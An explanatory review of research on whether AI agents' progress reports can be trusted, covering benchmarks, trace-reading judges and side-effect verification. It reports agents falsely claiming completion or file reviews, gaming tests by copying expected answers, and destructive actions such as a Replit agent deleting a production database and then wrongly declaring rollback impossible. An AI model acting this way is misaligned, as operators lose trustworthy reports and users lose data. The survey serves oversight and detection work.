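Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support, because ordinary conversations don't let researchers choose when a report is due. In one scenario, the user wants a meeting moved and its participants notified. The script supplies the history up to the moment the meeting is moved, and the model should then send a message tagged as unfinished. The model can fail by omitting the tag, formatting it badly, naming the wrong stage, or calling the next tool instead of replying.

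Six of the seven models in the main test gave correct reports significantly less often before completion than after it, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. The most extreme was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which reported correctly at 97.9% of the finished checkpoints but only 2.9% of those where one step was done and another remained. Most failures were missing tags or tool calls made instead of messages, but on τ²-bench the agents that tagged their messages mostly named the wrong stage. Putting the true stage in the model's context did not generally close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't be the whole explanation.

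If an agent leaves out a report, asking again often helps. Wang and colleagues took cases where three models had omitted the tag and asked a separate question about the stage, and 98% of the answers were correct. The right answer was "needs information" in all of these cases, which limits the result. Asking again did not help when the report was false. In 820 follow-ups to a wrong claim of completion, the models repeated the claim every time.

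The context around an unfinished step can also change an agent's report, even when the work is the same. When the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. The same misunderstanding could easily arise when an operator's agents pass work to each other.

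Wang and colleagues then ran eight models through the scenarios with different stop rules and checked the environment for success:

| Stop rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| the model's stage tag | 40.8% |
| a reply without a tool call | 53.8% |
| the environment's state, with a plain instruction to continue | 40.8% |
| the environment's state, with an instruction to continue and use default values | 81.1% |

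Under the first rule, a missing tag ended 22.7% of the runs, while a premature claim of completion ended only 1.6%. The best result came from a harness that checked the work itself, but the same check gave no improvement with a plainer instruction, because agents kept stopping to ask the user for details. Checking the world state can show that work remains, but the harness still has to get the agent to do it.

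### Reaching a goal without recognising it

A model can be good at a task but poor at noticing that the task is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two abilities separately for agents in simulated houses. The agent sees only images from its own viewpoint and gets no signal that an action worked. It must end each episode with a report, for example that it has succeeded or that a lamp is on. W is the share of episodes in which the house ends in the required state, and B is the share in which the agent also submits a correct report.

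Across 1,000 episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached their goals at almost the same rate (W), 40.4% and 39.9%. But the rates at which they both reached the goal and correctly reported it (B) were 37.1% and 17.4%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 thus correctly reported about nine in ten of the goals it reached, and InternVL3.5-38B fewer than half. InternVL3.5-38B often used up its steps without reporting at all, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to reporting states that did not hold. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents feedback on their actions, the agents reached more goals, but some models still reported badly. Making an agent better at its task therefore doesn't necessarily make its reports reliable.

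### Claimed file reviews that did not happen

A closing report usually covers more than the stage the task has reached. It may also say which files the agent read or which commands it ran, and the trace can directly contradict these claims. An overclaim is a report of work that the trace shows the agent did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark built to count overclaims.

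The benchmark has five tasks in which the agent reviews a collection of files: a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs and three code repositories. Nothing is broken or missing, and every collection fits in each model's context. The agent is told to report how it scoped its review. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This leaves 1,140 runs.

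To measure what the agent read, a program finds the lines in each file that appear nowhere else in the collection. If any one of these lines appears in a tool result, the file counts as touched. An agent can therefore search for a keyword, see a single line of a long file and get credit for the whole file. This is a very lenient criterion, and among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% still read less than half of the lines. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified these 774 runs:

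| Closing report of an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In another experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to delegate work to subagents increased the share of runs that touched every file, but 83–100% of each model's remaining incomplete reviews were misleading.

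Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. Unread text is the obvious explanation, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had entered their context and only 1.8% otherwise. False claims of a complete review remove the reader's reason to look for missed defects, though they don't cause the misses.

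These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make a thorough review laborious, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports in real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from ordinary use of coding agents. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and agents. The researchers compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The true share could be higher, since they left claims unresolved when evidence was missing.

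To find out what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but it had not updated some of the page's controls. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported a clean check from a summary line that did not show whether there were errors. |
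| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed. |

Some claims fall into more than one category. The set contains only errors that users noticed, so the proportions may differ for errors that nobody caught.

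Reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with action logs in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A low share is unavoidable, because a typical session has 59 actions and a typical report has four claims. The researchers also tested whether each report better matched the log or the plan the agent had stated before acting, by reducing all three to sequences of action types, such as read, write and execute. When the agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. Surprisingly, the more the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead (a rank correlation of 0.55).

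An operator who checks a plan's steps against the agent's closing report may therefore conclude that the agent followed the plan when it did not. However, in the same sessions, departures from the plan were unrelated to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the agent's earlier records. It extracts the checkable claims, searches the records for evidence on each one, and returns a verdict of faithful or unfaithful with the relevant excerpts. The error categories guide the search. For a claim of success, for example, FaithDetector checks whether the evidence covers everything the agent promised. It has no access to anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint.

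The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, using human annotations as the correct answers. The main score was macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags) into one number:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.9% precision and 87.0% recall, for an F1 of 88.9%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.2%, and its macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%. The same model had a macro-F1 of 80.42% when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector accepted 13% of unfaithful claims (its false-accept rate) and rejected 2% of faithful ones (its false-reject rate).

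However, the annotators worked from the same kind of records as the detector, and the test left out claims that those records could not settle. The score therefore measures how well FaithDetector agrees with careful human readers about what the records support, not how often the agent's claims were true.

Other models have done much worse at similar work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge claims that simple matching rules could not link to an action. On a sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The two studies used different claims and inputs, so comparing them doesn't show why one checker worked and the other failed. An operator should still test any checker against human judgements before relying on it.

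### Which claims a trace can refute

A trace is most useful for refuting an agent's claims about its own actions. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, the agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the text of the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the remote repository, and the log contained no push command. The first trace refutes the implied claim that the agent had run the tests, but the tests might still have passed if someone had run them.

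Refuting a progress report this way requires a trace that includes tool arguments, because without them a text search and a test run can look the same. It can also require the subagents' records, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect separately before they could conclude that neither the agent nor its subagents had read a file.

A trace can also contradict a claim about the world when a tool result contains the relevant fact. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported 14 pending to-do items, although its directory listing showed ten. But in many of their cases, the actions in the trace were real but the conclusion was wrong. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported that it was done, but the pull request tracked a branch in another repository and had not changed. Another reported that a new fix was deployed and healthy, based on a health result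 for the previous version. A third tested a plugin successfully against a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally.

The plugin hung when the user tried it. The first developer discovered the misplaced push by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts. Later checks on the production server showed that the old version was running. In all three cases, the deciding evidence came from the system the agent was supposed to change.

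## Can another model judge progress by reading the trace?

An operator who cannot rely on the agent's own report can give the trace to a second language model and ask whether the work succeeded. This trace-reading judge is easy to add because it needs no access to the systems the agent changed, though it does need the opt-in records of tool arguments and results. FaithDetector showed that a recent model can check an agent's report against its records, but published results on judging whether the task is done range from near guessing to about 90% accuracy.

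The judges may be failing because they overlook deciding evidence in the trace or put too much trust in a confident closing message, in which case a better model would fix the problem. Alternatively, the trace may not contain the deciding evidence. In the help-desk example, an applied change and a dropped one left the same trace, so even the most capable judge could not tell the two runs apart. Researchers can test these explanations separately by varying either the judge or its evidence while holding the other fixed.

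### False successes on τ²-bench

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The benchmark had scored 1,730 of them as failures. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A run counted as a false success if the message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted a problem or handed the customer to a human. Messages that matched both patterns or neither were classed as ambiguous.

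| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The sorting matched human labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The low telecom figure may reflect the simulated customer, who can check the phone and contradict the agent. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and has just 15 false successes.

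Advani then had five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judge about 300 of the runs. Advani tried five prompts, which had the judge read the whole trace, read it without the agent's last message, work through a checklist, see only the customer's requests and the tool activity, or go through the run turn by turn. Each answer included a confidence level, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

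Across all combinations, the best AUROC for separating false successes from true ones was 0.640, from Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the last message. GPT-4o scored between 0.458 and 0.545.

According to Advani, the judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. Removing the last message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges, though Llama's rose by only 0.004. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as claims of success and left the rest of each run unchanged. This changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 runs each. Tone therefore affects the judges, but it did not change their verdicts in most of the rewritten runs.

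Missing information is a less likely explanation here, because three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. They could have compared that list with the tool calls in the trace, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. However, Advani shortened tool results to 300 characters when converting runs to text, so if the judges read that version, some evidence may have been missing.

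The study is often relevant to arguments against trace-reading judges in general, but its main result suggests that the judges it tested were weak, and most of them are old. Sonnet 4.5, the newest, was also the best under every prompt. A current model might do considerably better on the same runs.

### Detectors that count words

Advani also trained much simpler detectors on runs with known outcomes. They represent a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those that are frequent in that text but rare in others (a method called TF-IDF). A standard classifier then learns which words and pairs distinguish false successes from true ones. When no task appeared in both the training and test data, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.849 and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 0.825. A neural network with 184 million parameters reached 0.827,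 which was no better than logistic regression. XGBoost took about a millisecond per verdict, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

Part of this score may come from how Advani labelled the runs. A failed run counted as a false success only if it contained a phrase claiming completion, but successful runs didn't have to contain one. Two of the most influential features were "has been" and "successfully". Removing the 30 most influential features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that the signal is spread over many words. But Advani split the runs at random for that test, so the detector, like the early-failure predictors, could have learned which tasks usually fail.

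Advani proposes using the XGBoost detector to choose runs for human review:

| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Flagged runs that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

If 10% of runs were flagged, reviewers would see nearly three quarters of the false successes, but half of the runs they opened would be fine. That is useful for choosing which runs to review, but too inaccurate for rejecting work automatically.

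The best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the published figures:

share of false successes = flag rate × precision / recall

For the detector this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge, whose precision was 58%, it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs would catch only 22% of the false successes even if every flag were correct. The detector also has the higher AUROC, which does not depend on the share of runs that are false successes, though by a smaller margin.

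The detectors lose much of their accuracy in a new domain. When Advani moved them between airline and retail, the AUROC fell to 0.70 for logistic regression and 0.67 for XGBoost, because the two domains use different words. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, logistic regression recovered to 0.83, but XGBoost fell further, to about 0.54. Like the early-failure predictors, these detectors depend on verified outcomes from the operator's own tasks.

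### The AppWorld figures

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld and reports an AUROC of 0.95 for the detector and at most 0.54 for the judges. These figures bear on a different question, so they aren't stronger evidence against judges.

The AppWorld data come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all models from 2024 or earlier. Advani kept 1,879 runs, all of which had failed AppWorld's tests. The agent had recorded its status as "success" in 1,425 of them and "fail" in the other 454. The published counts of runs used to test the detector also add up to 1,879, so the detector only separated false successes from failures the agent had reported. The agent's status field already gives an operator that information. An operator needs a detector that can tell which of the runs marked "success" really succeeded.

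The judges' AUROC has a similar problem. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" for all 200 runs in the test. A perfect judge that was equally sure every time would give every run the same suspicion score, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The judges' AUROC of 0.54 is therefore no evidence that they did badly. They also saw only the names of the API calls, without arguments or results, so the test provides little evidence about judges that read a full trace.

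### One judge, two views of the same run

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) kept the judging model fixed and changed how much of the run it read. The setting is a simulated support desk where a scripted agent always handles the case correctly. A program inserts one fault into a correct run and executes the altered calls again, so every faulty run has a matching correct one. Four types of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check.

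A judge built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each of these four types, which looks like partial detection. But it flagged the clean twins just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

which was exactly zero here. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction contributed too. With every step visible but a question only about the reply, paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69 instead of 1.00.

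The step-checking judge was much worse at spotting promises the agent had invented in its reply. Of the four that Mohammadi tested, the judge flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs, although nothing in the trace supported them. Some errors in this experiment therefore came from missing evidence, and others from a weak judge.

The perfect score on skipped checks calls for some caution. Mohammadi planted one clear fault per run, and each altered the trace, so the experiment could not test faults that don't appear in the full trace. A sample of 100 clean runs is also consistent with a false-reject rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of flagged runs would be faulty.

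### The progress-mirage pilot

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, built a task whose outcome could not be seen in the trace. They had seen this problem, which they call a progress mirage, in a real web service, where an agent loop approved all 57 of its evaluated cycles over about six weeks while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

In the experiment, an agent repeatedly edited the sign-up pages of a web application to get more people to sign up. After each edit, a simulator measured four properties of the pages: whether they had a clear sign-up prompt, their size, the number of steps and the length of the text. From these it calculated how many of a fixed group of synthetic users would sign up. The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks, so the agent could not look up the result.

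Park and Choi compared three evaluators that decided whether to keep or undo each of an agent's edits, testing each evaluator in three runs of six edits. The first accepted every edit the agent called an improvement. The second was a judge built on a stronger model than the agent's. It read the edited files, the exact changes, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject edits by default and warned that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups. The third accepted an edit only if simulated sign-ups rose.

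The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the edits left sign-ups unchanged or lowered them. Sign-ups started at an average of 33.3:

| Evaluator | Accepted edits that did not raise sign-ups | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured outcome | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

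The harm from accepting bad edits accumulated. When acceptance depended on the agent's own report, early edits made real gains and later ones eroded them, while the agent's record showed uninterrupted improvement.

The judge accepted 63% of the edits that raised sign-ups and 40% of those that did not, so it had some ability to tell them apart, at least in this small sample. Park and Choi's description of its decisions as effectively independent of the outcome is therefore too strong. The judge's errors were also reasonable. In one case it approved a new header section with a list of benefits, but the larger page reduced sign-ups by 23. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but not how strongly the simulator penalised size.

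In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that the same judge could check in the files, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. This time the judge accepted no unproductive edits. The evaluator that relied on the agent's report still accepted every edit, and half of them brought no improvement. This contrast is the pilot's best evidence that a judge does better when it can see the facts that determine success. The test is not clean, though, because counting form fields is also much easier than predicting what users will do.

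The numbers are weak evidence because the study used only one agent and three repetitions per evaluator, and Park and Choi do not name the models. They also invented the simulator, and a version that rewarded conventional design advice would have made the judge look better. In support of its design, they cite published web experiments in which about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. They also disclose that they changed their main measure. The draft plan counted only accepted edits with exactly zero effect, and all three evaluators scored 0% on that measure because the bad edits all reduced sign-ups.

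The outcome evaluator was bound to score perfectly because it used the same measure that the researchers used to grade it. That measure could also be a poor guide to what was valuable. When the agent removed the email verification step, simulated sign-ups rose by seven, which counted as an improvement. The judge had rejected the edit because it would bring in unverified sign-ups. That objection was sound, but the simulator could not take it into account.

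### Cheating that is visible in the code

Judges did far better in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that measures how often coding agents cheat on tests. The agents worked on 154 hard programming-contest problems and could read and edit the test files, so they could cheat by copying expected answers into the solution or by changing the tests.

On the 145 well-specified problems, the agents rarely copied answers. Claude Code did so most often, in 2.1% of cases. Another 20.7% of its solutions were heuristics, shortcuts that handle many inputs without solving the general problem. On nine problems whose tests contradicted the instructions or rejected valid answers, the three commercial agents copied answers 22–44% of the time.

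The judge received the problem and the final solution file, and classified the solution as cheating, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the well-specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. Tests hidden from the agents detected cheating less reliably. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed them, and four legitimate attempts across the three agents failed them because the code was too slow or missed an unusual case.

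These results are based on only 12 confirmed cases. GPT-5 missed two of them when all the problems were included, even the badly specified ones. It may have missed others, since Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged. Contest programs are also short, and the researchers note that judges have performed substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the code is spread over large projects.

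The results of *EvilGenie* and the progress-mirage pilot are compatible. A copied answer is visible in the solution file, so the judge could see the deciding evidence, as in the pilot's second task. The judge also had to decide only whether the agent had cheated, which is a narrower question than whether it had completed the task. About 21% of Codex's solutions and 35% of Claude Code's were legitimate but incorrect attempts, for which "no cheating" would be the right verdict.

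### Judges that can inspect the environment

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, varied both the judge and its evidence. Their benchmark has 516 runs from web research, file and database work, and office software. For the last two groups, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, so that a judge with tools could open the file or query the database itself. They report F1 scores, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100:

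| Judge | Trace only | With access to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.5 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

The scores in the table depend on both the evidence available and the model used as the judge. Giving the same model access raised its score by about 13 points, so the trace alone didn't provide enough usable evidence. But with only the trace, Gemini 3 Pro scored over 21 points higher than GPT-5.1 and also beat GPT-5-mini, which had access. These judges are all older than GPT-6 Astra, the model behind FaithDetector, so the trace-only scores may understate what a current judge can do.

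Access also does not guarantee a good verdict, because the judge still has to decide what to inspect and understand what it finds. Access raised GPT-5-mini's score by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but by less than two on database tasks. With access, its F1 was about 67 on both file and database tasks. A judge that approved every run would score roughly the same, since about half of those runs succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 improved when Shi and colleagues allowed it more rounds of interaction, but more reasoning effort did not reliably help either model.

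The highest recent accuracy comes from judges that are given screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the best judge correctly assessed 90.9% of 931 runs by phone agents. It used Gemini 3 Flash and a simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots from each run. Screenshots make a trace more informative because they show what the application displayed at each step instead of only what the agent wrote. For the same judging method, switching models changed accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

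However, the correct answers came from people who had watched the same recordings as the model, so the 90.9%, like FaithDetector's score, measures agreement with careful humans. If an application showed "saved" and then lost the change, both the people and the model would mark the run as a success.

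## How can an agent's side effects be verified?

To find out whether an application kept a change, someone has to look at the application's data. Even that can give the wrong answer, because a change goes through several steps after the agent requests it, and someone may check too early or look at the wrong record.

### From a tool call to a lasting change

Consider an invented refund. A customer bought three lamps on one order for €40 each. One arrived broken in March, and the shop refunded €40. In June a second lamp fails, and an agent has to refund another €40 to the customer's card. It calls a tool named `refund_order`, and the refund then has to get through six steps:

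| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The tool sends the request to the payment service. | The tool fails first but returns an ordinary reply. |
| Accepted | The service confirms that it has a valid request. | The service queues the request and later drops it. |
| Executed | The service processes the refund. | The service stops halfway. |
| Committed | The service stores the result permanently. | A crash wipes the result before the service stores it. |
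| Visible to others | The shop's accounts and the customer's bank show the refund. | Another system still has an old copy of the data. |
| Still there later | Nothing reverses the refund. | The bank returns the money because the card account has closed. |

A successful tool span doesn't show how far a refund has got, because tools reply at different steps and their spans look the same. If the tool waits until the payment service has stored the refund, the span is good evidence that the service committed it. If the tool queues the request and returns immediately, the span is evidence only that the request was accepted.

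A success message doesn't always mean that a command ran properly. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a thread on the coding editor Cursor's user forum, one user reports that every shell command in the editor's sandbox failed while the interface showed success. A reply calls these known issues.

A timeout is harder to interpret than a success or an ordinary error. Suppose the tool waits 30 seconds for the payment service and gives up. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have made the refund but its reply was lost. The span records an error in both cases, so an operator who treats it as a failure may be wrong. The harness will often call the tool again. If the first request did go through, the customer now has two refunds, but the trace shows a failed call followed by a successful one, which looks like a normal recovery.

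A refund can also be incomplete. It might require changes to the payment record, the order status and the stock count, and the service could crash after the first. A check of the payment record would then pass even though the order still appeared unrefunded. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which store all of the changes in a group or none of them, but a transaction rarely covers systems that belong to different companies.

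Changes can take time to reach every copy of the data. Eduard Agavriloae of the company OFFENSAI found that deleted access keys for Amazon's cloud service keep working for about four seconds, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. An operator who tried a key one second after deleting it could wrongly conclude that the deletion had failed. Repeating the check later solves this problem, but it can't show that the change will last.

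### Reading the record back

The most direct check is to look up the refund after the call. The lookup should take a separate path from the original request. For example, the harness could query the payment ledger with its own credentials. If the same tool writes and reads, one fault can affect both steps. For instance, a tool that connects to a test system by mistake will create the refund there and then find it there.

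The check also needs an expected value from outside the run. If the agent misreads the lamp's price as €45 and refunds that amount, a check that compares the refund with the agent's own calculation will pass. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which builds benchmark tasks that span several applications, reports this weakness in its automatically generated checks. Of 135 accepted final checks, 76 referred only to values computed during the run. The researchers replaced the intermediate values with known correct ones and took only the final outputs from the run. Similarly, the shop can take the refund amount from the order before the agent starts.

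The question has to be specific too. The answer to "Does this order have a €40 refund?" is "yes" before the agent does anything, because of the refund in March, and it is also "yes" if the agent issues the June refund twice.

### Comparing the state before and after

Comparing the order before and after the run avoids both errors. The refunded total starts at €40 and should end at exactly €80. If it is still €40, the new refund is missing, and if it is €120, the refund was issued twice.

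In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user on the Cursor forum describes how an agent's script gave 883 image files the same name. Each file overwrote the one before, and only one was left. The user suggests that the agent should have compared the number of files before and after, which would have revealed the loss. But an unchanged count would not prove that the contents had survived. To check the contents, a program can compare fingerprints of each file calculated before and after the run.

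A before-and-after comparison can miss a harmful change if its starting record is wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused an automation to misidentify which resources were real, so it erased a user's production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. A comparison based on the same mistaken record could have marked the deletion as correct.

Other people may also change the data during the run. Suppose the payment service delays the agent's request, and an employee issues the €40 refund by hand in the meantime. The total is now €80, so the comparison passes. When the delayed request runs, the customer gets a second refund. To anticipate this, the operator needs to know which request produced the first one.

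### Receipts and request identifiers

A receipt is the receiving system's record of what it did. For a refund, it might include a refund number, an amount and a status. It is better evidence than the agent's message if the operator gets it directly from the payment service, or if the service signs it so that any alteration can be detected. But a receipt for an accepted request doesn't show that the service carried it out, and even a receipt for a completed refund doesn't rule out a duplicate.

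A request identifier links each refund to its request. The harness creates a unique identifier before the first attempt and sends it with the request, and the payment service stores it with the refund. After a timeout, the operator can search for the identifier to find out whether the refund went through.

The service can also use the identifier to prevent duplicate refunds. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the service returns the original result instead of issuing another refund. Engineers call an identifier used this way an idempotency key. Duplicates can still occur if the harness creates a new identifier for every attempt, or if the agent is unsure about the first call and starts a new call with a new identifier. Every tool call for the same owed refund therefore has to use the same identifier. A retry can also cause a duplicate if it arrives after the service has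 discarded the old identifier.

### Unwanted changes elsewhere

An agent can make the intended change and also damage something else. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user reports asking an agent to move a project folder to another drive. The agent then tried to delete the empty original folder, but a quoting error made its command delete everything on the C: drive. A check that the old folder was gone would presumably have passed.

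To catch such damage, the operator has to compare everything the agent could have changed before and after the run and investigate any unexpected difference. AppWorld does this with its databases, but only the agent and its tools are active there. In a real shop, hundreds of unrelated orders might change during the run. The operator can make the comparison manageable by restricting the agent's permissions and looking up which changes were made with the agent's credentials. Some side effects, such as emails, may leave no trace in the shop's database, so the operator also has to check the email system.

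The following table applies these checks to four possible outcomes of the June refund. In the duplicate case, the harness retried with a new identifier after a timeout. In the last case, the agent made the correct refund but also cancelled another of the customer's orders.

| Check | One refund | Accepted, then dropped | Duplicate refund | Refund and a cancelled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A €40 refund exists on the order | pass | pass | pass | pass |
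| The service issued an acceptance receipt | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The latest identifier leads to one completed refund | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The order's refunded total rose by exactly €40 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| The customer's whole account changed exactly as expected | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Only comparing the whole account detects all three bad outcomes. It would still miss a refund made by an employee while the agent's request was waiting in the queue, but searching for the agent's identifier would reveal this. The shop should also repeat the check a few days later in case the bank has returned the money.

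An operator can test a check by planting errors in correct work, as Abrich did with AppWorld. *Veritas* (2026) applies this method to 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks. It altered correct solutions to make 133 new versions, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. The alterations were harmless in 34 of these, which still met every requirement, but the other ten failed at least one. The shop could likewise plant a duplicate refund in a copy of its database to see whether its check catches it.

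### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost his files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that his GitHub post has since been deleted, so reconstructing the incident means relying partly on accounts that summarise or quote it.

Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a WinBuzzer article carried by the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed moving the files to a new folder instead. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*.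 This can happen when a move command treats the missing folder's name as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the previous one.

According to Slashdot, Gupta discovered the problem when he couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. The agent searched for the files and eventually told him that they were lost. Its message, quoted in a copy of a Hacker News discussion on frontpage, said that the folder command "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to an unknown location. This was another guess about the state of the disk, and it conflicts with the account that the moves had overwritten most of the files.

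The message also says security restrictions prevented the agent from searching outside its project folder. If so, the agent could try to move files to a location it could not inspect, and only the harness or Gupta could have verified the result.

Listing the new folder before moving anything would have shown that it didn't exist. Counting the files afterward would also have revealed the problem, but too late to prevent it. When an action can destroy data, the operator has to verify the conditions it depends on before taking it.

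The accounts don't show whether the failed command returned an error. If it did, the harness could have used ordinary telemetry to stop the run. If it failed silently, only checking the disk would have helped.

### The Replit rollback

An agent can also report that the situation is worse than it is. In the same month, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted data from a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He later wrote: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had accepted the agent's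 report, he might have given up on recoverable data.

### Correct results from faulty procedures

Even a perfect check of the final state can pass work that the operator should reject. Suppose the agent makes exactly one €40 refund but tells the customer to expect €60, or skips a required inspection of the lamp. The payment records are correct, and the fault appears only in the trace. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success, which is the reverse of a false success.

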